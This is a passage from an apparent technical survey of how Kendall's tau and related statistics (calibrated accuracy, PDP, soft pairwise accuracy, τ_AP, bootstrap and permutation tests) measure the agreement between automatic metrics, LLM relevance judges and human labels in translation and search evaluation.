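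Calibration also assumes that a given difference means the same anywhere on the metric's scale, so that 0.1 and 0.2 are as far apart in quality as 100.1 and 100.2. Deutsch and colleagues tried relative differences instead and found little change. The ties that calibration creates also don't form a consistent ranking. With ε = 1, scores of 1 and 2 tie, and so do 2 and 3, but 1 and 3 don't.

### Does calibration favour metrics with decimal scores?

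Perrella and colleagues object that calibration can't treat all metrics alike, because a threshold can create ties but can't remove them. Calibration can therefore adjust the number of ties to the test set for a metric with finely graded scores, but it can't reduce the number for a metric with only a few possible scores.

One test of this used GEMBA-MQM and MaTESe, two metrics whose scores look like MQM labels. It added a random number to each score, too small to change the order of any two different scores. This noise breaks ties at random but adds no information, so a fair statistic should rank the noisy copies no higher than the originals.

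Perrella and colleagues then removed some tied or untied pairs from the Chinese–English data of WMT 2023 to create 13 samples with different shares of human ties. When ties were rare, the noisy copies scored significantly higher than the originals. With no human ties, noisy GEMBA-MQM would have ranked second and the original second to last. As ties became more common, the copies' scores converged with the originals'.

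Breaking a metric's ties at random gains agreement with humans on, on average, half of Tₘ, the tied pairs that humans ranked, and loses it on all of Tₕₘ, the pairs that humans also tied. This increases overall agreement whenever Tₕₘ is less than half of Tₘ. Otherwise, calibration finds a threshold slightly larger than the noise, which restores the original ties. The noisy copy therefore gets the better of the two results on every test set, whereas the original metric can't break its ties. The original's best threshold stayed at exactly 0 until humans tied 39% of the pairs, and after that it moved only in jumps.

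Choosing ε on separate data doesn't solve the problem. When Perrella and colleagues set aside 20% of the test set for calibration and varied its share of ties, the ranking of the metrics changed. Metrics with decimal scores did worse when the calibration set's share of ties was far from that of the test data. Deutsch and colleagues saw a similar effect with BLEURT-20, another trained metric. For English into German, a threshold from the 2021 data changed its 2022 accuracy by only about 2%. For Chinese into English, where the share of ties had risen from 23% to 41%, the threshold did not carry over. Deutsch and colleagues conclude that each metric should get its best threshold on the test set itself, while Perrella and colleagues advise against calibrating there.

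The objection seems right about the direction of the bias, though its size in a real competition depends on how often humans tie. In the samples, the share of human ties ranged from 15% to 53%, similar to the range in WMT's own test sets. Part of the problem is that a metric gets no credit for a tie on a pair that humans ranked. A developer who gets equal scores for two translations will pick one and be right about half the time. Giving half a point for such ties, as τ₁₄ does, would remove the gain from adding noise, but finely graded metrics would still be more flexible.

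### Counting how large a mistake is

Like tau, tie-aware accuracy still gives every pair equal weight, however large the mistake. For some years after WMT moved to 0-to-100 ratings, its organisers counted only pairs with a large gap between their human scores, so that the human order was reliable.

Pairwise Difference Pearson (PDP), the compromise measure from *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, keeps all the pairs within an input but weights them by size. Write Δm for the difference between two outputs' metric scores and Δh for the difference between their human labels. Each pair counts in both directions, so that the result doesn't depend on which system comes first. The averages of the differences are then zero, and the Pearson correlation over all same-input pairs reduces to

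PDP = Σ Δm·Δh / √(Σ Δm² × Σ Δh²).

PDP is closely related to τ-b, but it also takes the sizes of the differences into account. Replacing each difference with its sign (+1, −1, or 0 for a tie) turns PDP into τ-b over all same-input pairs. The numerator becomes proportional to C − D, and the two sums in the denominator count the pairs the metric ranked and the pairs the humans ranked.

Suppose a text has three translations with human labels 0 (flawless), −1 (one minor error) and −25 (unreadable). One metric scores them −1, 0 and −25, swapping the two good ones. Another scores them 0, −25 and −1, swapping the one with a minor error and the unreadable one. Each metric gets one of the three pairs wrong, so tau is 0.33 for both. The pairwise differences are 1, 25 and 24 for the human labels, −1, 24 and 25 for the first metric, and 25, 1 and −24 for the second. PDP is therefore 1199/1202, or 0.998,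 for the first metric and −526/1202, or −0.44, for the second.

To find out which errors matter to each statistic, DiIanni and Deutsch built an artificial metric for each MQM error category. Each metric used the human raters' annotations but counted only the errors in its category, so it detected those errors perfectly. They scored these metrics against the complete human labels, then checked whether the high-scoring categories were those with severe errors or those with many errors. The table gives Spearman correlations across categories.

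| Property of the error category | PDP | Tie-aware accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Total points lost | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Average weight of an error | 0.74 | 0.30 |
| Number of errors | 0.40 | 0.66 |

Both statistics are higher for metrics that find the categories that lose the most points overall. PDP depends more on how serious the errors are, and accuracy more on how frequent they are. The dependence on seriousness is an advantage only to the extent that the weights are right. The 5-point penalty for a major error is a convention, and a rank-based statistic depends less on it.

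The noise test in which only pooled Pearson fell was one of four that DiIanni and Deutsch ran on the 2024 English–German labels. In each, they measured how far every statistic fell towards its value for random scores. The other three had these results:

- With random noise in every score, pooled Pearson and PDP fell least.
- With a constant added to all the scores of one system, pooled Pearson and PDP again fell less than per-input Pearson and tie-aware accuracy.
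- With a single score set to an extreme value, pooled Pearson and PDP fell more than the other two, which limit the effect of any one score.

A statistic that falls less is not always better. A metric that unfairly favours one system will mislead anyone who uses it to choose between different systems' translations of a sentence, and a statistic that hardly reacts to this bias makes the fault hard to see. DiIanni and Deutsch reply that system-level statistics exist to catch it. None of the four tests changes the metric's scale nonlinearly while keeping the scores in the same order, for instance by taking logarithms. That would lower PDP but leave tau unchanged, so the tests omit the case where tau has its clearest advantage.

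Better evidence for PDP comes from human raters. WMT collected extra rounds of MQM labels for its 2023 data, and DiIanni and Deutsch scored two of these rounds as if they were metrics. For English into German, the two rounds ranked first and second under PDP, ahead of every automatic metric, but fifth and eighth under tie-aware accuracy. If human experts judge translations better than programs do, PDP's ranking is more plausible.

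A drawback of PDP is its sensitivity to outliers. A pair with a difference of 100 on both scales adds as much to the numerator as 10,000 pairs with a difference of 1. DiIanni and Deutsch consider this the lesser problem because researchers can inspect the data and cap extreme scores, whereas random noise is always present. But the 2024 labels went down to −100, though most lay between −25 and 0. Anyone using PDP on such data should at least check whether the result holds when extreme scores are capped. *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty* (2025), which compares predicted with human scores, uses τ-b instead of Pearson because most segment scores from WMT 2024 lay in a narrow band, such as 90 to 100, and the few low ones would have had too much influence on Pearson. The risk with tau is that, within such a narrow band, it depends mostly on the small differences that raters are least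 sure of.

### What the shared tasks use now

In 2023 WMT replaced τ-b with calibrated tie-aware accuracy, which it used alongside Pearson. Its organisers removed Pearson in 2024 because people use metrics to rank translations and systems much more often than to estimate an absolute score. They then evaluated metrics on individual translations by calibrated accuracy within each input, and on systems by soft pairwise accuracy, which accounts for how certain each ranking is. Lavie and colleagues kept both statistics in 2025.

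Calibration made significance tests require more computation. To test whether two metrics differ, the organisers repeatedly swap some of the metrics' scores at random, and each new set of scores would need its own threshold. In 2024 they therefore fixed each metric's threshold in advance, marked each pair as right or wrong for each metric, and randomly swapped these marks instead of the scores.

WMT announced that its 2026 competition would grade metrics by their correlation with human scores, for segments and for whole systems, and left the details until later. Its use of PDP for segments brought back a form of Pearson's correlation two years after the organisers had dropped it. IWSLT uses τ-b for individual translations and soft pairwise accuracy for systems. When τ-b is computed for each input and then averaged, results are comparable only if the table also gives the number of inputs on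 which τ-b was defined for each metric.

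## How certain is a tau computed on a small sample?

The system-level taus from WMT's 2022 English–German data are based on 14 systems. A different set of 14 systems, or different texts, would have given every metric a somewhat different tau. The size of the difference depends mostly on the number of items ranked, which is usually small at system level.

### The spread of tau when there is no agreement

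Suppose a metric's ranking has nothing to do with the human one. Line up n outputs in the human order, best first, so that every ordering of the metric's scores is equally likely. For each output, count how many of the outputs before it have a lower metric score. For the i-th output the count is equally likely to be any number from 0 to i − 1, whatever the other counts are, so its variance is (i² − 1)/12. The counts add up to D, the number of discordant pairs, and their variances add up to n(n − 1)(2n + 5)/72. Since τ = 1 − 4D/(n(n − 1)), the variance of tau is 16/(n²(n − 1)²) times that:

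Var(τ) = 2(2n + 5) / (9n(n − 1)).

For ten systems, the variance is 50/810, or 0.062, so the standard deviation is 0.25. Tau also changes in steps, because reversing one pair changes C − D by 2.

| Number ranked (n) | Pairs | Smallest step in tau | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 0.2 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 45 | 0.044 | 0.25 |
| 14 | 91 | 0.022 | 0.20 |
| 16 | 120 | 0.017 | 0.19 |
| 58 | 1,653 | 0.001 | 0.09 |
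| 100 | 4,950 | 0.0004 | 0.07 |

With ten systems, about one useless metric in six gets a tau above 0.25, and the highest tau among 20 independent useless metrics is typically about 0.45. The five summaries in the first example gave a tau of 0.6, which means two of the ten pairs were discordant. Of the 120 possible orderings, 14 have two discordant pairs or fewer, so a random ranking does at least as well 12% of the time.

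### Why a test against zero rarely settles anything

The formula holds for a metric unrelated to human judgement, so it can only test whether tau differs from zero. Researchers seldom doubt that it does, and want to know how high a metric's true tau is or whether one metric is better than another.

For the first question, the standard tool is the Fisher transformation, which stretches the scale of a correlation so that its errors follow a roughly normal curve. For tau, the 95% interval runs between the two values of

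tanh(arctanh(τ) ± 1.96 × √(0.437/(n − 4))).

Thompson and colleagues compared 21 metrics on these systems. The strongest had a tau of 0.63 and the weakest a tau of 0.25. The formula gives an interval of 0.31 to 0.82 for the strongest and −0.15 to 0.58 for the weakest, so even these two intervals overlap.

Pooling makes the sample larger, but a pooled tau far above zero doesn't show that a metric can rank translations of the same segment. Here, 14 systems and 1,315 segments give 18,410 outputs, for which the variance formula gives a standard deviation of 0.005. By that measure, REUSE's pooled tau of 0.057 on this test set was more than ten standard deviations above zero, even though REUSE ranked translations of the same segment worse than chance.

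That standard deviation is too small because the outputs aren't independent. If a segment is hard, most of its 14 translations will be poor, and a metric that detects the difficulty will get many pairs right at once. If all 14 translations were identical, there would be only 1,315 separate observations, and the standard deviation would be 0.018. Outputs from the same system are also dependent, because a metric that scores one system's style too low will do so across many segments. Adding segments doesn't average out this error, because there are still only 14 systems.

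### Resampling systems, inputs or both

Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, estimate the uncertainty from the data itself, without a formula. Their method is a form of the bootstrap, which imitates the drawing of new samples by drawing again from the sample at hand:

1. Draw N systems at random from the N in the data, putting each one back, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
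2. Draw M inputs in the same way.
3. Collect the human labels and metric scores for the drawn systems on the drawn inputs, and compute the correlation.
4. Repeat many times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval.

Resampling only the systems (step 1) gives an interval that covers other systems on the same texts, and resampling only the inputs (step 2) gives one that covers the same systems on other texts. People normally use a metric on new systems and new texts, so they need both steps. Drawing systems with replacement pairs some of them with themselves (one pair in ten, on average, when there are ten systems). τ-b is the better variant here because it leaves those pairs out, while τ-a would count them and shrink towards zero.

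Deutsch and colleagues compared the methods by splitting the systems and inputs of three summarisation datasets in half, computing a 95% interval on one half and checking whether it contained the correlation on the other. They did this 1,000 times per dataset, using Pearson's correlation and QAEval, a metric that uses question answering to judge a summary's content. The table gives the share of intervals that contained the other half's correlation, as a range over the three datasets.

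| Method | System-level | Per-input |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher transformation | 72–87% | 100% |
| Resampling systems only | 76–81% | 72–73% |
| Resampling inputs only | 58–70% | 62–73% |
| Resampling both | 82–98% | 88–93% |

Deutsch and colleagues take 95% as the target coverage and conclude that resampling both systems and inputs is best. That target seems too high, because the correlation on the other half is also a noisy estimate. In the textbook case, a correct 95% interval contains a second estimate of the same precision only about 83% of the time. Resampling both may therefore give intervals that are a little too wide. At system level, resampling systems alone comes closer to 83% than resampling both on two of the three datasets, though its coverage there is slightly too low. For per-input correlations, resampling both still does at least as well. Resampling inputs alone gives intervals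 that are too narrow by either target. It also did worse than resampling systems alone in most comparisons, which suggests that the choice of systems contributes more uncertainty than the choice of inputs.

The intervals for tau were wide. ROUGE-2, which counts the pairs of adjacent words a summary shares with a reference summary, had a system-level interval of 0.49 to 0.74 on a dataset with 58 systems and −0.09 to 0.84 on one with 16. On the smaller dataset, ROUGE-2 could be ordering anywhere from less than a tenth to more than half of the system pairs wrongly. Deutsch and colleagues think the true value is unlikely to be near either end of an interval, but they advise researchers to rely less on automatic metrics.

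The per-input intervals were much narrower. A tau over 14 systems on a single segment is very noisy, but the average over 1,315 segments is much less noisy, provided the metric's errors on different segments are mostly unrelated.

### Testing one metric against another

One metric may be better than another even when the confidence intervals for their taus overlap. Both taus are computed on the same outputs and human labels, so an unusual set of systems may raise or lower them together. A paired test accounts for this by testing the difference between the taus directly.

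From 2016, WMT's organisers used Williams' test, a formula for comparing two correlations that share a variable. It assumes normally distributed scores and rarely detects a difference when the correlations are moderate. Deutsch and colleagues applied it to the 231 pairs of metrics from WMT's 2019 German–English data, where the average system-level correlation was about 0.9, and found 81 significant differences. When they shifted the correlations down to an average of 0.6, only three differences remained significant.

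They propose a paired permutation test instead. Its idea is that if two metrics were equally good, exchanging some of their scores would not matter:

1. Put both metrics' scores on a common scale, by subtracting each metric's mean and dividing by its standard deviation.
2. Compute the difference between the two metrics' correlations with the human labels.
3. For each output, toss a coin, and on heads swap the two metrics' scores.
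4. Compute the difference again, and repeat steps 3 and 4 many times.
5. The p-value is the share of repetitions in which the difference is larger than the original one.

The coin can also be flipped once per input or once per system. If it is flipped once per system and there are only five systems, there are just 32 possible combinations of swaps.

Deutsch and colleagues measured how often each test detects a real difference by comparing ROUGE-1, which counts shared single words, with a copy that was given only a random part of each summary. The permutation test that swaps individual outputs detected the difference most often. A paired bootstrap detected it less often, and almost never at system level. Williams' test almost never detected it at either level. WMT adopted the permutation test in 2021.

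Deutsch and colleagues expect the conclusions of this test to hold for new systems as well as new inputs, which seems too optimistic at system level. Swapping scores output by output over a thousand inputs mixes the two metrics so thoroughly that both shuffled versions end up near the average of the originals and rank the systems almost alike. Nearly any difference in system ranking will then look significant, even with five systems. This may explain part of the test's high detection rate, since the simulation measured how often a test finds a real difference but not how often it reports one that doesn't exist. A cautious researcher could also report the bootstrap interval for the difference between the two taus.

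Comparing many metrics also raises the risk of false positives. Twenty-one metrics make 210 pairs, and even if all the metrics were equally good, about ten pairs would differ significantly at a 5% threshold. Deutsch and colleagues used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. On their summarisation data, only QAEval and BERTScore, which compares texts using a neural language model, beat ROUGE in several of the settings. With tau in place of Pearson, QAEval no longer beat ROUGE-2 at system level on the 58-system data.

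WMT's organisers also group metrics into clusters. They start with the best metric and work down the ranking, opening a new cluster at the first metric that differs significantly from any metric in the current one. They warn that this can put two metrics in different clusters even when the difference between them is not significant.

### Soft pairwise accuracy

Because tau weights every pair equally, it can change when two nearly equal systems swap places on a slightly different test set. Thompson and colleagues point out that careful developers check whether the difference between two systems' metric scores is statistically significant, as well as which system scores higher. A good metric should therefore give the same statistical confidence in each comparison as human labels do. Soft pairwise accuracy (SPA), which WMT uses for ranking systems, is based on this reasoning.

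For systems i and j, a permutation test swaps the two systems' scores on randomly chosen segments 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of swaps that give i a lead over j at least as large as its real one. A value near 0 means that i is clearly better, a value near 1 that it is clearly worse, and 0.5 that the two look the same. Running the test once on human labels and once on metric scores gives p_human and p_metric, and

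SPA = 1 − the average of |p_human − p_metric| over all pairs of systems.

Rounding every p-value to 0 or 1 would turn SPA back into pairwise accuracy. Some invented pairs show the difference.

| p_human | p_metric | Pairwise accuracy | SPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 0.01 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.56 |
| 0.45 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 0.45 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.56 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.02 |

In the third row, the metric and the human labels prefer different systems, but there is little evidence for either preference, so SPA deducts little. In the fourth row, the metric picks the right system but with more confidence than the human labels support, so SPA deducts almost half the credit.

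Thompson and colleagues tested SPA on six WMT datasets from 2022 and 2023. On all six, removing some of the systems changed the ranking of metrics less under SPA than under pairwise accuracy. For two strong metrics, MetricX-23 and xCOMET, SPA also had narrower confidence intervals, which stabilized with fewer segments. On the 2022 English–German data, pairwise accuracy gave 21 metrics only 11 different values, while SPA gave each metric a different one. The number of metric pairs that differed significantly rose from 108 of 210 under pairwise accuracy to 163 under SPA. Averaged over the six datasets, SPA produced 31% more significant differences and 40% more clusters than pairwise accuracy.

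SPA is harder to interpret than tau. A tau of 0.6 means that the metric and the human raters order eight pairs out of ten the same way, but an SPA of 0.8 has no such direct interpretation. In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao and colleagues note that p-values are neither effect sizes nor calibrated probabilities, and call SPA a heuristic measure of agreement. SPA also depends on the size of the test set, because adding segments pushes the p-value of any real difference towards 0 or 1. And it can penalise a metric that is less noisy than the human raters, when the metric detects a small but real difference that the raters' noise hides.

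### Combining a few labels with many metric scores

When tau has a wide interval, a developer can't be sure whether to trust the metric. The same paper, from August 2026, offers a way to compare two systems without relying on the metric being trustworthy. It builds on prediction-powered inference, a statistical technique that combines a few hard-to-obtain measurements with many easily obtained predictions.

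Suppose raters have labelled both systems' translations of 80 segments, and system A leads by 2.0 points. On those segments a metric also puts A ahead, by 0.04 on its own scale. On 800 unlabelled segments the metric has A ahead by 0.05. The labelled segments were apparently a little unkind to A, so the estimate should go up:

estimate = human lead + λ × (metric's lead on unlabelled segments − metric's lead on labelled ones).

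The factor λ converts metric points into human points. If λ is 20, the estimate is 2.0 + 20 × 0.01 = 2.2. If a metric always scores A too high, it does so on both sets of segments, so the bias cancels. The estimate is therefore unbiased for any fixed λ, even with a bad metric, but a bad metric does not make it more precise. Gao and colleagues estimate the best λ from the data.

How much precision the metric adds depends on r, the Pearson correlation across segments between the two systems' difference in human labels and their difference in metric scores. With L labelled and U unlabelled segments, the variance falls by the fraction r² × U/(L + U). When U is much larger than L, this fraction is about r², which is also the share of human labels that the metric saves. The Prediction-Powered Saving Ratio is the average of r² over all pairs of systems.

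The trials used six WMT datasets with complete human labels. Gao and colleagues kept the labels for 20 to 200 segments, hid them for 800 others, and repeated this 1,000 times for each setting. The combined method found real differences between systems more often than human labels alone. Metric scores alone did badly. With GEMBA, the prompted language model, they gave very narrow intervals, but only about 30% of these contained the true difference, when 95% should have. Adding the human labels brought this close to 95%, and the intervals were still narrower than those from human labels alone.

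The savings are modest. The best metric saved 15.5% of the labels for English into German, 9% for Chinese into English and 19% for English into Chinese. A saving of 15.5% makes a confidence interval only about 8% narrower. These are some of the system-level results on the 2022 English–German data:

| Metric | τ-b | SPA | Labels saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMET-20 | 0.670 | 0.848 | 9.1% |
| MetricX-XXL (trained on MQM labels) | 0.626 | 0.831 | 15.5% |
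| MS-COMET-22 | 0.626 | 0.804 | 6.8% |
| YiSi-1 | 0.626 | 0.800 | 3.8% |
| BLEU | 0.451 | 0.708 | 1.3% |
| REUSE | −0.363 | 0.327 | 0.8% |

Three of the metrics have the same tau, yet one of them saves four times as many labels as another. The savings depend on how well a metric compares two systems segment by segment, which a tau over system averages doesn't measure. COMET-20 has the highest tau of the 31 metrics but ranks tenth in labels saved. Of the 465 pairs of metrics on this dataset, 412 differ significantly in saving ratio, 306 in SPA and 196 in tau.

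In simulations with 20 labelled segments and no real difference between the systems, the usual normal-curve test falsely detected a difference in 7% to 12% of trials instead of 5%, because it estimates λ and the variances from so little data. A permutation version stayed near 5%. Gao and colleagues treat each human label as exact, ignoring disagreement between raters, and have tried the method only on translation.

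### What to report with a tau

A reader can judge a tau only if the report gives:

- **The numbers of systems and inputs.** For a system-level tau, "74 of 91 pairs" is clearer than 0.63. For a per-input tau, the number of inputs left out as undefined belongs here too.
- **The grouping**: pooled, per-input, per-system or system-level.
- **The variant**, such as τ-b, and what it does with ties.
- **A 95% interval**, and whether it comes from resampling systems, inputs or both.
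- **A paired test** for any claim that one metric beats another, with the unit it swaps and the number of comparisons made.

With only five or six systems, a list of the pairs the metric misranked may be more informative than a confidence interval for tau.

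## When does a high tau overstate a metric's quality?

A high tau can be a poor guide for developers choosing between systems, even if its confidence interval is narrow. Developers usually choose between good systems, but tests often include poor ones that almost any metric ranks below the good ones. Each poor system adds pairs that are easy to rank, which raises tau.

Suppose a test has ten good systems and five bad ones. A metric ranks every good system above every bad one but orders the systems at random within each group. The 15 systems form 105 pairs. The metric correctly orders all 50 pairs that contain one good and one bad system. It gets half of the other 55 right on average, so they add nothing to the expected value of C − D. The expected tau is 50/105, or 0.48, although the metric is useless for choosing among the ten good systems. BLEU's system-level tau on the WMT 2022 English–German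 data was 0.451, and a reader can't tell from that figure alone whether BLEU ranked the strong systems correctly or only separated them from the weak ones.

The same calculation works for other mixes. In each row below, the metric sorts systems into the right quality group and guesses within it.

| Systems in the test | Pairs | Pairs across groups | Expected tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 good, 1 bad | 55 | 10 | 0.18 |
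| 10 good, 5 bad | 105 | 50 | 0.48 |
| 10 good, 10 bad | 190 | 100 | 0.53 |
| Five groups of 15 | 2,775 | 2,250 | 0.81 |

With five groups the expected tau reaches 0.81, a value that most readers would take for a very good metric.

A single bad system has little effect on tau, because it takes part in only ten of the 55 pairs among 11 systems. Its effect on Pearson's correlation grows with its distance from the other systems. If the ten good systems show no correlation and the bad one lies five standard deviations below their average on both scales, Pearson's correlation is 0.69. At ten standard deviations it is 0.90.

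### Outliers and the best four systems

Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, found this problem in WMT's 2019 results, which used Pearson correlation. Two of the 22 English–German systems were much worse than the rest. The table shows three metrics' correlations with and without those two systems. ESIM is a trained neural metric, and YiSi-2 compares a translation with its source text instead of a reference.

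| Metric | All 22 systems | Without the two outliers |
|---|---|---|
| ESIM | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| BLEU | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| YiSi-2 | 0.92 | −0.01 |

YiSi-2 detected the bad systems and little else. A metric that only detects bad systems has an expected tau of about 0.17 on 22 systems, so the weakness would have been visible in YiSi-2's tau. When Mathur and colleagues drew random samples of ten from the 22 systems, every metric's Pearson correlation was above 0.97 if the sample included the worst system.

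To find outliers, Mathur and colleagues take each system's distance from the median human score and divide it by 1.483 times the median of all those distances. They remove a system if the result exceeds 2.5. They use only human scores, because a system on which the metric and the humans disagree is evidence about the metric and should stay. Removing outliers sometimes raises the correlation. For Gujarati into English, most metrics scored one very weak system too high, and removing it raised BLEU's correlation from 0.83 to 0.97. Mathur and colleagues advise against reporting only the correlation without outliers, because that would hide a real error.

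In 2019, WMT's organisers computed each metric's correlation over all the systems for a language pair, then over fewer and fewer of the best ones. The leading metrics often reached 0.9 over all systems. In seven of the 18 language pairs, the correlation fell as the weaker systems were removed, and it was near zero or negative among the best four. This looked like evidence that metrics fail on high-quality translation.

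Mathur and colleagues doubted that reading. They moved a window of four systems up the ranking instead of shrinking the set, so that each correlation came from the same number of systems. The correlations varied widely along the whole ranking. For German into English, BLEU agreed perfectly with the human scores on the systems ranked second to fifth, but its correlation was −1 on those ranked first to fourth. Four systems are too few for a reliable correlation. Tau has the same problem, since four systems make only six pairs and the tau of a metric unrelated to human judgement has a standard deviation of 0.49. The high overall correlations came partly from easy comparisons, but the 2019 data can't show how good the metrics were at ranking the top systems.

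### Giving more weight to the top of the ranking

Tau counts every pair of systems equally, so it doesn't show whether the errors fall among the best systems or the worst. Researchers in information retrieval, the study of search systems, ran into this problem early. Their main evaluation series is TREC, which the US standards agency NIST has run since the 1990s. Search systems return ranked lists of documents for a set of queries, NIST's assessors grade the documents for relevance, and a formula turns the grades into a score for each system.

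Assessors can't grade every document, so they grade a pool of those that the systems ranked highest. In *A New Rank Correlation Coefficient for Information Retrieval*, Yilmaz, Aslam and Robertson (2008) checked how closely two much smaller pools reproduce the official ranking of the systems in the TREC 8 competition. One pool held each system's first document for each query, and the other held its first six.

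| Systems compared | Tau, first document only | Tau, first six documents |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.733 | 0.898 |
| Best ten | −0.378 | 0.156 |
| Worst ten | 0.955 | 0.909 |

Retrieval researchers often treat two rankings with a tau of at least 0.9 as equivalent. The six-document pool almost meets that standard, but it ranks the ten best systems little better than chance.

Yilmaz and colleagues propose a variant called AP correlation, or τ_AP, that gives more weight to errors near the top. Go down the metric's ranking from second place. At each rank i, count the systems placed above this one that really are better, and call this C(i). Dividing by i − 1, the number of systems above, gives the share in the right order. τ_AP is the average of these shares over ranks 2 to N, rescaled to run from −1 to 1:

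τ_AP = (2/(N − 1)) × Σ C(i)/(i − 1) − 1, summing over i = 2, …, N.

A high tau can hide mistakes among the best systems, because tau counts every discordant pair equally. Suppose eight systems have the true order 1 to 8. One metric ranks them 4, 3, 1, 2, 5, 6, 7, 8, and another ranks them 1, 2, 3, 4, 8, 7, 5, 6. Each ranking has five discordant pairs out of 28, so tau is 0.64 for both. τ_AP is instead based on the share of systems placed above each system that are truly better than it. For the first metric, this share is 0 at ranks 2 and 3, 1/3 at rank 4, and 1 at ranks 5 to 8. The average is 0.62, and doubling it and subtracting 1 gives a τ_AP of 0.24. The second metric makes its mistakes at the bottom, where each one is divided by a larger number, so its τ_AP is 0.77.

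When errors fall evenly over the ranking, τ_AP and tau have the same expected value, so a gap between them shows whether the errors are concentrated near the top or the bottom. On the TREC 8 data with one document per system, tau was 0.733 and τ_AP was 0.609. A simulated ranking with the same tau but randomly placed errors had a τ_AP of 0.736. In another test, Yilmaz and colleagues ranked all the TREC 7 systems using relevance grades only for the documents that one system had found. Tau was 0.954, well above the usual threshold, and τ_AP was 0.864, but the system ranked first by these grades was actually the eleventh best.

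τ_AP reduces the effect of weak systems without removing it. The metric that guesses among ten good systems and puts five bad ones below them has an expected τ_AP of 0.30, compared with a tau of 0.48. The heavy weight on the top also makes τ_AP jumpy. With 15 systems, swapping the first two costs 0.143 and swapping the last two 0.010, while either swap costs tau 0.019. If the best two systems are nearly equal, a good part of τ_AP depends on a coin toss. The coefficient also needs one of the rankings to be the true one, since exchanging the two changes its value, and the original formula has no rule for ties. A simpler remedy is to print tau for the strongest systems next to tau for all of them.

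### Relevance labels written by AI

Large language models can now do the assessors' grading at a fraction of the cost. To check a model's grades, researchers usually score every search system twice, once from the human grades and once from the model's, and compute tau between the two rankings. Here the metric is the score from the model's grades, and the human label is the score from the human grades.

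Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues (2024) made this comparison in *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, for 77 entries from 19 teams in a TREC 2024 competition. Their tool, UMBRELA, prompts GPT-4o to grade each passage from 0 to 3. They used the 27 queries for which NIST's assessors did all the grading by hand, and scored the search systems in three ways. nDCG@20 and nDCG@100 reward relevant passages near the top of the first 20 or 100 results, and Recall@100 is the share of all relevant passages that appear in the first 100.

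| Score | System-level tau | Per-query tau, averaged |
|---|---|---|
| nDCG@20 | 0.890 | 0.553 |
| nDCG@100 | 0.944 | 0.767 |
| Recall@100 | 0.929 | 0.829 |

Upadhyay and colleagues found high system-level tau values and concluded that their automatic grades can replace human ones for ranking systems, but those values depend on averaging over queries. For nDCG@20, the system-level tau fell to 0.768 when the team used only a third of the queries.

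Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, objected that weak systems had raised the tau of 0.89. They recomputed it using only the systems, out of 75, that scored best under the human grades.

| Systems compared | Tau, original systems | Tau, after re-ranking with UMBRELA |
|---|---|---|
| Best 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Best 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
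| Best 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Best 10 | not given | 0.38 |
| Best 5 | not given | −0.40 |

The middle column shows how easy the weak systems were to rank. A tau of 0.89 over all 75 systems means that about 150 of their 2,775 pairs are discordant. For the best 60, a tau of 0.84 means that about 140 of 1,770 pairs are discordant. The 15 weakest systems are therefore in more than a third of all pairs but only about ten of the discordant ones. Among the best 20, the two sets of grades disagree on one pair in four. The system that UMBRELA's grades ranked first was fifth under the human grades.

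Some of this drop would occur with any metric, because the best systems are close together and 27 queries leave a lot of noise, as Clarke and Dietz acknowledge. Sampling error over systems doesn't seem to explain all of it, since the Fisher formula gives intervals that don't overlap, 0.23 to 0.71 for the best 20 systems and 0.85 to 0.92 for all 75, though entries from the same team aren't independent. Upadhyay and colleagues had no second set of human grades, so we can't tell whether a second group of human assessors would have agreed with the first any better.

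The right-hand column comes from a simulation of what might happen if search developers adopted UMBRELA. Clarke and Dietz sorted every system's results by UMBRELA's grades, then scored the new lists with both UMBRELA's grades and human ones. The sorting generally improved the systems by human standards, so developers would have a legitimate reason to do it. But it also removed most of the differences between the systems' UMBRELA scores. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 under UMBRELA's grades but between 0.68 and 0.72 under the human grades. An entry designed to exploit automatic grading ranked fifth under UMBRELA's grades and 28th under the human ones. A tau calculated from systems that don't use the metric can therefore overstate how well the metric will rank systems that do.

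Balog, Metzler and Qin (*Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, 2025) found a related bias in experiments on older TREC data. Language models used as graders favoured search systems that also used language models to rank results. The graders also often missed small differences between systems that were statistically significant under human grades. Balog and colleagues add that TREC compares dozens of very different systems, while a practitioner often compares two versions of the same system.

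Papers still usually offer a tau over all systems as evidence of a metric's quality. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) again reports high agreement at system level and weaker agreement within queries, for 46 entries and 22 queries. *NormasTCU* (2026), a study of search in Brazilian Portuguese, reports taus of 0.79 to 0.87 between rankings of 15 systems by precision in the first ten results. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) reports 0.90 to 0.93 for 16 systems. With 16 systems, a tau of 0.90 means that six of the 120 pairs are discordant, which is enough to reverse the order of the best four. τ_AP would then be 0.60. Both Brazilian Portuguese studies plot the rankings, so readers can see where the swaps occur.

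### Do the systems differ in meaning or in fluency?

The mix of systems can also favour one kind of metric over another. An MQM score adds up errors in meaning and errors in fluency. Suppose three systems lose 1, 2 and 3 points for meaning and 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 for fluency. Their totals are 1.3, 2.2 and 3.1, so the human scores rank the systems in the same order as meaning alone, and a metric that measured fluency perfectly would get a tau of −1. If the systems had instead lost 2.1, 2.2 and 2.3 points for meaning and 3, 2 and 1 for fluency, the totals would be 5.1, 4.2 and 3.3, and the same metric would get a tau of 1.

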